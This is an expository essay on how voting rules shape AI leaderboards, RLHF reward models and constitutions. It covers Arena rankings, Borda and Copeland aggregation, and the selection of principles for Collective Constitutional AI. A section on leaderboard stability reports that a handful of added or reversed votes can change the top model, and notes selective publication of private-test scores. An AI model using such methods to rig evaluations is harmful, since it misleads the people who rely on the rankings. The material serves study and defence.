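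Haghtalab and colleagues propose *local stability* as a remedy. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable set for every k. In Profile 1, the Bradley-Terry ranking fails at k = 3 because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of one third. At k = 5, the 40% is twice the limit. The ranking a f b c d e is locally stable.

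The condition doesn't constrain first place, since at k = 1 the limit is 100% of users. It is therefore useful for choosing a shortlist but not for naming the best model. It also ignores how strongly people prefer the missing model, since it uses only the order of their preferences.

### Building a ranking that represents large groups

The proposed method needs several comparisons from each user. To choose k models, it works in rounds:

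1. Find a lottery over sets of about k/2 models that is approximately stable for the user population, so that a random set from the lottery meets the stability limit on average.
2. From the sets in the lottery, choose the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in a random set from the lottery at least about a quarter of the time.
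3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat with the rest, halving the number of places each time, until the method has chosen k models.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied, so their number falls faster than the number of places. Ignoring sampling error, the first round adds at most 8/k to the share of users who prefer a given outside model to the final set, the second at most 4/k, the third at most 2/k and so on, for a total of at most 16/k. To build a ranking, the method chooses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists each model when it first appears. This raises the bound fourfold, to 64/k.

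These guarantees are too weak for an ordinary leaderboard. A share of users can't exceed 100%, so the 16/k bound is uninformative for sets of up to 16 models, and the 64/k bound is uninformative for the first 64 places of a ranking. The case for practical use rests on the simulations, which also include a simpler version that adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee.

The first simulation mixed several Mallows populations with different central rankings of 20 models. The proposed method found stable sets, while the Bradley-Terry top k often failed when users stayed close to their group's central ranking. The second simulation used Arena data. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models, treated the 20 largest prompt categories as groups of users, and used the Bradley-Terry ranking from each category as that group's central ranking. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed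 at k = 4 and k = 5 with the least variation within groups (φ = 0.1), failed only at k = 5 with φ = 0.5, and passed at every k with φ = 0.9. Both versions of the proposed method passed in every case.

The group weights suggest that an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the failures. It was the favourite in the two largest groups, which made up 30% of the population, but Bradley-Terry ranked it sixth. Thirty per cent is above the limits for four and five models (25% and 20%) but below the limit for three. The ranking still served these users fairly well. One group's second choice was the released Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other's was a version of GPT-4o, and Bradley-Terry ranked those two models first and second. This counts as a failure under the definition, but it is much milder than the one in Profile 1, where 40% of users get only their worst options.

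Running the method on a public site would be difficult because the site has to choose each user's next pair based on their earlier answers. In one run with φ = 0.5, the method sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons per user and a maximum of 95. The simpler version sampled 74,150 users, with a median of five. Neither version can use votes that a site has already collected, which Haghtalab and colleagues list as an open problem. They also assume that each user's preferences between models stay the same from one prompt to the next. Stronger forms of representation look even harder. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that one such standard, which gives larger groups more places, is impossible to verify for a set of k models even if users rank k models at a time.

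### How few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2026) showed that removing a small number of comparisons can change which models lead, so the top of the ranking could be unstable even if everyone agreed on what to measure. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend that paper's method from dropping votes to reversing and adding them. They use the slope and curvature of the Bradley-Terry likelihood to estimate each vote's effect on the gap between two models, change the most influential votes first, and then refit the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result. The table gives the number of changes that replaced the top model.

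| Data | Votes | Dropped | Reversed | Added, with chosen outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | More than 5% of votes |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | More than 5% of votes |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | More than 5% of votes |

Dropping 24 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team, so they were about as sensitive as the data in the first two rows. The counts are upper limits, because the search picks votes one at a time and could miss a smaller set.

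The lead depended on five votes out of 57,477 mostly because the top two models were nearly tied. With 64 models, the average model took part in about 1,800 of those votes. If its matches were even, chance alone would move its number of wins by about 21 in either direction, so five votes is well within the noise. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter criterion, under which the challenger's confidence interval has to end up wholly above the leader's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. Randomly chosen changes barely affected the ranking.

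The finding therefore supports publishing ties, but it is only weak evidence against Bradley-Terry in particular. Under any rule, small changes in the votes can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores, as with D and E under Borda among the 55 evaluators. The perturbation study also doesn't compare Bradley-Terry with another rule on the same votes.

Deliberate manipulation is different because an attacker doesn't choose votes at random. Nine added votes were enough to change the leader in the first row, and anyone can vote on the site. However, the attacker must recognise the target model before the names appear, which is one reason Arena filters prompts that ask a model who it is. The data set was also a sample, so a lead based on many more votes could be harder to overturn.

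Developers can influence the ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for undisclosed private testing, which let some developers try several versions and publish only favourable scores. If ten equally good versions have scores with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. A different aggregation rule wouldn't fix that, but new votes would. Since September 2025, Arena has marked an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the model's public release.

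*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that retiring models made the rankings less reliable, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model could reorder many others. Arena limits this effect by keeping votes from retired models' matchups in the fit after delisting the models. But it can't collect new votes on them, so models added later are never compared with them directly.

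### When the rule makes no difference

In some head-to-head data, the choice of rule doesn't change the ranking. Wang and Deng (2026), in *DashArena*, asked seven language models to build interactive data dashboards for 120 tasks and included dashboards made by people as an eighth entrant. An AI judge compared the dashboards in pairs. Bradley-Terry, average win rate and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley-Terry's logistic curve with a normal one, all gave the same order, with GPT-5.5 first.

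This agreement follows almost mathematically from comparing nearly every pair on every task. Eight entrants form 28 pairs, so 120 tasks would give 3,360 results, and Wang and Deng had 3,325. When all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry must give the same order as the win rate, and the missing 1% could only swap a very close pair. The normal and logistic curves also have nearly the same shape. The test shows that the choice of curve didn't matter here, but it doesn't cover Copeland or Kemeny, and a website with uneven match-ups could get a different result.

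Other choices affected the DashArena ranking more than the aggregation rule did. Giving each topic equal weight swapped DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose confidence intervals overlapped. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the order of two of the 28 pairs. That test used only 20 comparisons per pair, so noise may explain some of the difference. An operator with nearly complete data would probably learn more from adding a second judge than from trying another aggregation rule.

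More generally, the pairwise rules agree when three conditions hold:

- The models' chances of winning follow a single order, in the sense of strong stochastic transitivity, and each model beats those below it more often than not.
- Every pair has the same number of votes, or the same total weight.
- There are enough votes to separate neighbouring models.

Win totals and majority results then both follow that order, so Borda, Bradley-Terry, Copeland and Kemeny all return it. But Haghtalab and colleagues' Profile 1 meets all three conditions if enough people vote, so all four rules can agree on a top three that 40% of users dislike.

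### Splitting voters into random halves

To run Aggregation by Consistency on a head-to-head leaderboard, the operator should keep all of one person's votes in the same half, just as copies of one AI judge belong together. Suppose X beats Y by 600 votes to 400, but one enthusiast cast 200 of X's votes and everyone else voted once. If the operator splits the votes individually, X leads in both halves almost every time. When each person's votes stay together, the half without the enthusiast is evenly divided on average, so the halves disagree about half the time. This disagreement is useful because it reveals that X's lead depends on one person. Wang and Deng apply the same principle to confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single comparisons.

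The operator would then fit each candidate rule to each half and compare the two rankings, giving less weight to models whose votes split unevenly. Sequential Elo should do badly, because each half's ratings depend mostly on its latest votes.

Anonymous voting makes this test hard to run. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, so it can link at least some votes to users. But on a site open to everyone, a person who returns on another device may count as a new voter and end up in both halves. Outsiders have less data. LMArena said in its leaderboard policy that it releases only a fraction of its data, and the public example for its *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, loads only the names of the two models and the winner. Those columns are enough to reproduce a ranking, but they only allow a split by vote, not by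 voter.

Haghtalab and colleagues' two profiles are also indistinguishable unless we know which votes came from the same person. Two votes from each person, one on a versus b and one on e versus f, would be enough to distinguish them, because among users who prefer a to b, everyone in Profile 1 also prefers e to f, but only half do in Profile 2.

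## Reward models: the rule hidden in the training loss

Developers of language models also collect votes between pairs of responses, but they use them for training instead of publishing a ranking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the votes train a *reward model*, which can then score responses that no annotator has seen. The process up to that point has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt x.
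2. An annotator picks the better of two responses, or ranks several, and each ranking is then broken up into pairs.
3. The developer pools the comparisons from all annotators.
4. Training fits a reward function r by minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

This is a Bradley-Terry fit with rewards as strengths. Summing the loss terms aggregates the annotators' preferences. If two annotators disagree about a pair, their terms pull the rewards in opposite directions, and the minimum is a compromise between them. A developer can run all four steps without thinking of them as a vote. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules that often escape explicit normative scrutiny.

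### Pooled labels give a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the rule the compromise follows. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. It proves that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context orders responses by Borda count, here the average share of annotators who prefer a response to each alternative. The proof is the win-total argument for Bradley-Terry, with shares of annotators in place of wins.

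The mathematics is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Zermelo and credit Anderson and co-authors with an earlier statement of the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what the result means for a reward model trained on the preferences of people who disagree.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses a b c, 40% rank them b c a and 5% rank them c b a. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

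| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| **b** | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| **c** | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

Response b gets the highest reward, although a is the first choice of 55% and beats both alternatives head to head. The fitted reward for b is 0.44 higher than for a, which implies that b would win 61% of their comparisons, but it wins only 45%. Later training can magnify b's advantage. In the standard formulation, the final model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(kr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and k sets how strongly training favours high rewards. At k = 10, the odds of b against a rise by a factor of about 80.

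That result may suit someone looking for a broadly acceptable answer, since nobody ranks b last, while 45% rank a last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to averaging, across annotators, the percentile each one gives a response among all the alternatives. An annotator's favourite therefore gets the same credit whether they find it vastly or only slightly better than the rest. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the Borda order matches the order of average utility. The two can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority, as in the paper's example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students.

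The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Without equal sampling, the winner can change. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which the Borda count compares each response with a random draw from the distribution that produced the responses. In the example, if c makes up less than one-ninth of the language model's responses, a gets the highest reward instead of b, even though the annotators and the loss are the same.

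The reverse can happen if the language model keeps paraphrasing c, because every near-copy gives b another easy win. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the response space. This limits the effect of near-copies, but the developer has to choose a measure of similarity.

Hidden context can also come from instructions instead of annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public data set, HH-RLHF, in which some labels favour the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a chatbot to misbehave. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness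 labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

Their alternative method estimates a distribution of scores for each response and ranks responses by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of the distribution. The better version of this method reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction. In the original data, the prompt often revealed which instruction applied, so the context wasn't really hidden from the reward model.

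### A majority vote before training

When a developer has several labels for each comparison, taking a majority vote and training only on the result can change the reward order, even though this looks like routine cleaning of noisy data. In the example, the three training labels become a over b, a over c and b over c, so a has two wins, b has one and c has none. The reward order changes from b a c to a b c, although the annotators and the loss function are the same.

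Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that this relabelling turns the fit into the Copeland rule. The fit still orders responses by their wins, but each majority contest now counts as one win, whatever its margin. If every annotator ranks all the responses, the resulting order respects unanimity and puts any Condorcet winner first.

After relabelling, a Condorcet winner never loses, so Bradley-Terry has no finite fit unless training adds a small penalty on large rewards. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers fits with such a penalty, so more wins still mean a higher reward.

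The relabelling also works only if the panels are large enough to find the population's majority. Suppose the developer asks three random annotators about each pair, and the reward model averages over many prompts that divide people in the same way. A panel of three prefers a to b 57% of the time and b to c 99% of the time. The summed win rates are then 1.15 for a and 1.42 for b, so b still gets the highest reward. With odd-sized panels, a overtakes b only when each pair has at least 19 annotators. When contests are this close, three labels per pair therefore give a result much closer to Borda than to Copeland.

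It's hard to say which rule deployed systems use. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce labels to a majority vote before training, but Xiao and colleagues think each comparison usually has only one label, because a second would double the cost of annotation.

### One label per comparison

When each comparison has only one label, that label is also the majority label, so pooled labels and majority labels are the same data. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in this case, the ordinary fit ranks a Condorcet winner first and returns the majority ranking whenever one exists. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite failing so many axioms.

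This seems to contradict the Borda theorem, which says that the fit can rank a Condorcet winner second, only because "Condorcet winner" refers to different data in the two results. Xiao and colleagues use the term for the response that wins all its comparisons in the collected labels, where each pair has one vote, while Siththaranjan and colleagues use it for the response that beats each alternative among all annotators.

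In the example, if a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs, b wins both of its comparisons with probability 43%, a wins both of its own with probability 30%, and c with probability 2%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The theorem therefore puts b first more often than a, even though a is the population's Condorcet winner. Across many similar prompts, the reward model averages these outcomes, which again gives 1.40 for b and 1.10 for a.

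I therefore doubt that single labels explain the success of RLHF. The theorem guarantees that the reward model reproduces a consistent set of labels, but those labels may depend on which annotators saw each pair. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental, and warn that it could disappear if developers start collecting several labels per comparison. They also show that, with single labels, the fit can fail unanimity. If the only labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, all three responses get equal rewards, even though every label on a and b favours a.

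### When features limit the rewards

All the results so far let each response have its own score. A real reward model also has to score new responses, so it computes rewards from features. Changing the score of one response then changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, under the name *linear social choice*. Each response has a known list of features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and training chooses only the weights. This corresponds to freezing a pretrained language model and training one final layer on top. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights.

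Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry then fails unanimity, as does every other method that minimises a loss from a broad family of convex functions. Bradley-Terry also fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever one exists and some choice of weights can produce it. Both failures occur even when every annotator submits a complete ranking.

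For example, suppose each response has two features. 60% of annotators score a response by adding the first feature to twice the second, and the other 40% score it by the negative of the first.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 1) | 7 | −5 | 0.51 |
| b | (3, 1) | 5 | −3 | 0.31 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−0.001, 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

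Everyone prefers d to c, but the fitted reward model gives d the lower reward. Most of the loss comes from the disputes over a and b, which differ from c and d by several units on the first feature. To fit those disputes, training puts a weight of about 0.10 on the first feature and almost none on the second, and these weights happen to rank c above d.

A reward gap of 0.0001 between two nearly identical responses would hardly affect anyone, and the proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on near-copies. But the reward model uses the same weights to score responses outside the training data. A new response with features (−1, 1) is clearly better than c for every annotator, yet its reward is about 0.10 lower than c's.

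Training on majority labels solves only part of this problem. Ge and colleagues show that it restores pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule based only on majority results can guarantee unanimity. Xiao and colleagues get both properties from majority labels because they let every response have its own score. When features restrict the possible rankings, the Copeland ranking may not be one of them.

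To get both properties, Ge and colleagues propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, where Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity:

1. Count each response's wins in pairwise majority contests.
2. Consider only rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the response with the most wins among those that can come first in such a ranking.
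4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

A linear programme can check whether a response can take a given place, and the number of checks grows only with the square of the number of responses. In the example, the rule returns a b d c, the majority ranking. The rule requires the majority preference on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs. It doesn't require complete rankings, but one label per pair isn't enough to establish either the majority preference or unanimity.

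Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) goes further with an algorithm that handles incomplete preferences and majority cycles. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm's rankings violated unanimity and pairwise majority consistency less often than those of linear Bradley-Terry. The paper leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently with many responses.

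### Larger models and better comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For each degree, however, they construct a data set with too many responses for the polynomial to fit freely, such as eight responses for degree two. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a large reward model fails on the data its developer has.

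Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by changing the comparisons instead. In the four-response example, the first feature dominates because the responses differ so much on it. They prove that, under suitable assumptions about the loss, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

For Bradley-Terry, symmetry explains why. Let u be the difference between two responses' features, θ the fitted weights, and P(u) the share of annotators who prefer the response that u points towards. At the best fit,

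E[σ(θ·u) u] = E[P(u) u],

where E averages over all directions. The left side points along θ, because no other direction is special. For the same reason, each annotator's contribution to the right side points along that annotator's own weights. So θ points along the average of the annotators' weights, after each set of weights has been scaled to length 1. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the average does too.

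In the example, this would give weights in the ratio −0.13 to 0.54, and both d and the new response would rank above c. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. The 60% who share the same weights are a majority on every pair, so the majority ranking is always theirs, but the fitted weights lie between their weights and those of the other 40%.

The table shows which properties each method guarantees.

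| Labels and data | Rewards | Unanimity | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all pairs equally often | Any score for each response | Yes | No |
| Majority vote on every pair | Any score for each response | Yes | Yes |
| One label per pair | Any score for each response | No | Yes, for the labels collected |
| Pooled | Linear | No | No |
| Pooled, uniform directions and equal lengths | Linear | Yes | No |
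| Majority vote on every pair | Linear | No | Yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Linear | Yes | Yes |

Unanimity may matter less with human annotators than the table suggests. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that hardly any comparison is unanimous in a large group, so they consider the axiom more relevant when the evaluators are a few written principles. A developer with thousands of annotators has more reason to care about the table's last column.

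### Cycles and richer features

A reward model always produces a ranking, so it can't represent a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function matches the majority on every pair if and only if no cycle exists. It also proves that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of responses grows.

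The simplest case, where three annotators rank responses at random, shows why. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Nine responses contain three separate groups of three, so the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³, or 16%. With 300 responses it exceeds 99%. The theorem also covers some less random preferences, but people who judge the same answers usually agree much more than this. A single cycle among poor responses also does little harm, since training moves the model away from all of them.

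The result concerns what a reward function can express, not what training returns. The example with a, b and c has no cycle, and any rewards in the order a b c would match every majority. Training on pooled labels still returns b a c, because it fits the rewards to the percentages as closely as possible, and no Bradley-Terry model can match 55%, 55% and 95% at once. RLHF can therefore go against the majority even when there is no cycle.

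In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how cycles interact with the choice of features. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss any predictor could achieve given the true win rates, and split the excess into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features that don't distinguish between some responses. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single scale of rewards can fit, given those features.

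In their example, response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. With features that distinguish all three responses, the best reward model scores them equally, and the excess is entirely agreement cost. With coarser features that merge two of the responses, the cycle is no longer visible, and the excess is entirely embedding loss. The total excess is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, so the finer features don't reduce it.

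Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can hurt, and in their experiments an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest total loss. I think the theory supports a weaker conclusion. If the new features only add information, the part of the reward model that turns features into a score can ignore them, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The agreement loss may grow, but at the best fit it can't grow by more than the embedding loss shrinks. Majority cycles alone therefore can't cause the worse results with many features. Something else must contribute, such as limited data, a restricted scoring function or imperfect training.

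### Answering in proportion to opinion

A language model can vary its answers, so another option is to divide them among the competing views. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the model could give that response 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching* and show that ordinary reward learning achieves it if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly and the final model gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). The relabelling that makes RLHF follow the majority would destroy this property, because it turns the 60% into 100% before training starts and so removes the minority's preference from the data.

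When Bradley-Terry doesn't fit, probabilities proportional to exp(r) can differ greatly from the share of annotators who put each option first. In the example, the probabilities would be 52% for b, 34% for a and 14% for c, although 55% of annotators put a first and only 5% put c first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality directly. Their method infers which mixes of opinion groups could have produced the observed pairwise win rates, then builds a policy that represents those groups in proportion to their size. In the example, the win rates narrow the first-choice shares to 50–55% for a, 40–45% for b and at most 5% for c. The method also satisfies monotonicity and unanimity, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. An adjustable setting moves the policy from proportional representation towards always choosing the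 Condorcet winner.

Proportional answers suit questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 40% of annotators prefer a false answer, few people would want the model to give it 40% of the time.

### Testing the rules on halves of the annotators

A developer could use Aggregation by Consistency to choose between pooling labels and taking majorities. For each rule, the developer would repeatedly split the annotators at random into two groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and compare how the two models rank the same new responses to held-out prompts.

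Rewards can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Training uses only the differences between those rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

As on a head-to-head leaderboard, the candidate rules must be computable from pairwise results alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional scoring rule that meets this condition. Besides Copeland and Kemeny, the list could include *maximin*, which scores a response by its worst pairwise result, and different weightings of the data, such as the one that discounts near-copies.

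If 100 annotators ranked a, b and c in the example's proportions, the expected disagreement would be about 0.04 pairs for Borda and 0.63 for Copeland. The test would therefore select pooled labels, which favour b. Copeland does worse because two of its three contests are 55 to 45, and the result can easily flip in a random half of the annotators. With 10,000 annotators, both rules would be almost perfectly consistent, and the test would give little help in deciding whether a or b should win.

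Reward models add several difficulties to this calculation. The most obvious is the amount of training, since three candidate rules and ten splits would require 60 reward models. Freezing the language model and training only the final layer each time would take less compute, but linear rewards can break properties that the rule would otherwise have, so the result might not carry over to the full reward model.

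Sparse labels are a more basic problem. With one label per comparison, pooling and majority voting are the same method, so there is nothing to test. With three labels, a random split puts two in one half and one in the other, or all three in the same half. The majority of one label is that label, and two labels either agree or cancel out. Models trained under the two rules would therefore get nearly the same information in each half, even if the rules differ on the full data. Close contests like the one between a and b take 19 labels to resolve in the majority's favour, so a fair test would need about 40 per comparison before the split.

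Annotators also often see different prompts. If one group saw more coding questions, for example, the two reward models could disagree even if both groups had the same preferences. Giving both groups the same prompts avoids this.

Training also adds noise. Two runs on identical data can produce different rewards if they start from different random values or read the data in a different order. The developer should therefore train some models twice on the same half. If those pairs disagree on 10% of comparisons and models from opposite halves disagree on 12%, most of the measured inconsistency comes from training, not from the annotators. A rule could then score best on the test because its labels are easier to fit, which is useful to know but doesn't make it a better way to combine opinions.

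The papers discussed here evaluate methods by axiom violations, jailbreak rates or excess loss. They don't report how closely reward models agree when trained on random halves of the annotators, so they provide no evidence on whether pooled or majority labels would give higher agreement on real data. A small study to test this looks feasible. It could start with a few hundred prompts, many labels for each comparison and frozen features, then use full training for the two best rules.

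Since the reward model is only a means of training another model, it would also help to compare the answers that the two reward models lead to. One way that takes little compute is to generate, say, sixteen responses to a prompt and check whether both reward models score the same one highest. This ignores disagreements about poor responses, which the final model should rarely produce.

None of this is possible if the developer keeps only the majority label. Storing every label with an anonymous annotator number takes very little space and lets the developer switch rules or run the test later.

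## Constitutions and rubrics: combining principles

Developers can replace many annotators with written principles and have a language model judge responses against them. They often call a list of general principles a *constitution*, and a list of criteria for answering one prompt a *rubric*. Both involve aggregating twice, first when someone turns many people's views into one list, and again when a judge or a formula turns the verdicts on several principles into one score. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is a product of aggregation, and that resolving conflicts between its principles still takes discretion.

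### From people to a list of principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the method:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
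2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, a platform for online deliberation. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other.
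5. Each statement's score, its *group-aware consensus*, was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second.
6. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
7. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that".

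Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only 70% of the smaller group does. About 90% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.70, so the statement fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. Every selected statement had at least 72% support in each group, but a large overall majority wasn't enough for selection.

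Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public one and Anthropic's. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, and the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models did equally well on language and maths tests. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. However, its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

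These results suggest that public input needn't make a model less capable. They provide little evidence about the selection rule, because no third model was trained on statements selected in another way. The tests also didn't measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

### What separate votes leave out

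Participants voted on each statement separately, so nobody had to say which of two popular principles should take priority when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left those trade-offs to the model. Separate ratings can also miss what people value in a list as a whole. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), factuality was an important factor when participants chose between two constitutions, but ranked only tenth when they rated the 20 principles one by one. Single ratings also showed no significant difference between the constitutions on six of seven dimensions.

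AI systems can also write the list. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models each draft a checklist for the same question, and a further step keeps only the items that a majority of the drafts support. This vote removes one model's odd ideas, but it would also remove an item about a dangerous drug interaction if only one of three models noticed it.

Another approach infers principles from people's choices between responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that could explain the choices, removes near-duplicates, and keeps the principles that do well when tested against the data. It aims for a short list that lets a model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible, which favours majorities. If 70% of the choices fit "prefer the more detailed answer" and 30% fit the opposite principle, the second will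 predict the choices poorly overall, even if a consistent minority holds it.

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, try to recover more of the reasoning behind each choice. Simulated personas debate each comparison and produce competing rationales, from which the method derives its principles. A language model or a decision tree then applies them. The tree can make one principle matter only when another is satisfied, which a sum of separate scores can't do. On two benchmarks of creative writing and similar tasks, the method predicted people's preferences better on average than the alternatives. Language models acting as annotators also preferred its constitutions. But because the personas are simulated, better prediction doesn't show that the people concerned would endorse the principles.

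### Three responses and three principles

Once the list exists, the second step needs its own rule. Suppose a judge scores three responses from 0 to 10 on three principles.

| Response | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Z | 7 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 4 |

Adding up the scores picks Z, maximizing the minimum score picks Y, and plurality picks X, which comes first on two principles. A strict priority order picks X if either of the first two principles has top priority, and Z if the third does. Counting how many principles each response passes picks Y if the pass mark is 5, X if it is 8 and Z if it is 10.

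A developer who prefers Y for its balance can't get it by adjusting the weights in a sum. If the weights add up to 1, Y beats X only when the third principle's weight is above 3/7, and it can beat Z only when that weight is below 1/3. No weights meet both conditions, because a coin flip between X and Z has expected scores of 8, 6.5 and 6, which are at least as good as Y's on every principle. Someone who cares about average performance may be right to reject Y, but a user who sees only one response doesn't get the average.

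### Drawing one principle at random

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic introduced in 2022, compared each pair of responses on one randomly drawn principle instead of scoring every response on every principle. A language model chose the response that fitted the principle better, and these choices were used to train a reward model. Huang and colleagues used the same method for both of their models.

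Each label follows a single principle, but training pools the labels. With enough comparisons and a flexible reward model, the result is therefore a Borda count with principles as evaluators, just as it is when annotators are the evaluators. In the example, X gets 4 points, Z gets 3 and Y gets 2.

Repeating a principle gives it more weight. If the third principle appears twice, Z rises to 5 points and overtakes X, which stays at 4. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements partly for this reason, whereas Anthropic's earlier constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues also mention keeping every statement and sampling the more popular ones more often. That would weight principles by their popularity among participants, which isn't the same as importance. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be friendly without thinking friendliness matters more than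 accuracy.

### Weighted sums and holistic scores

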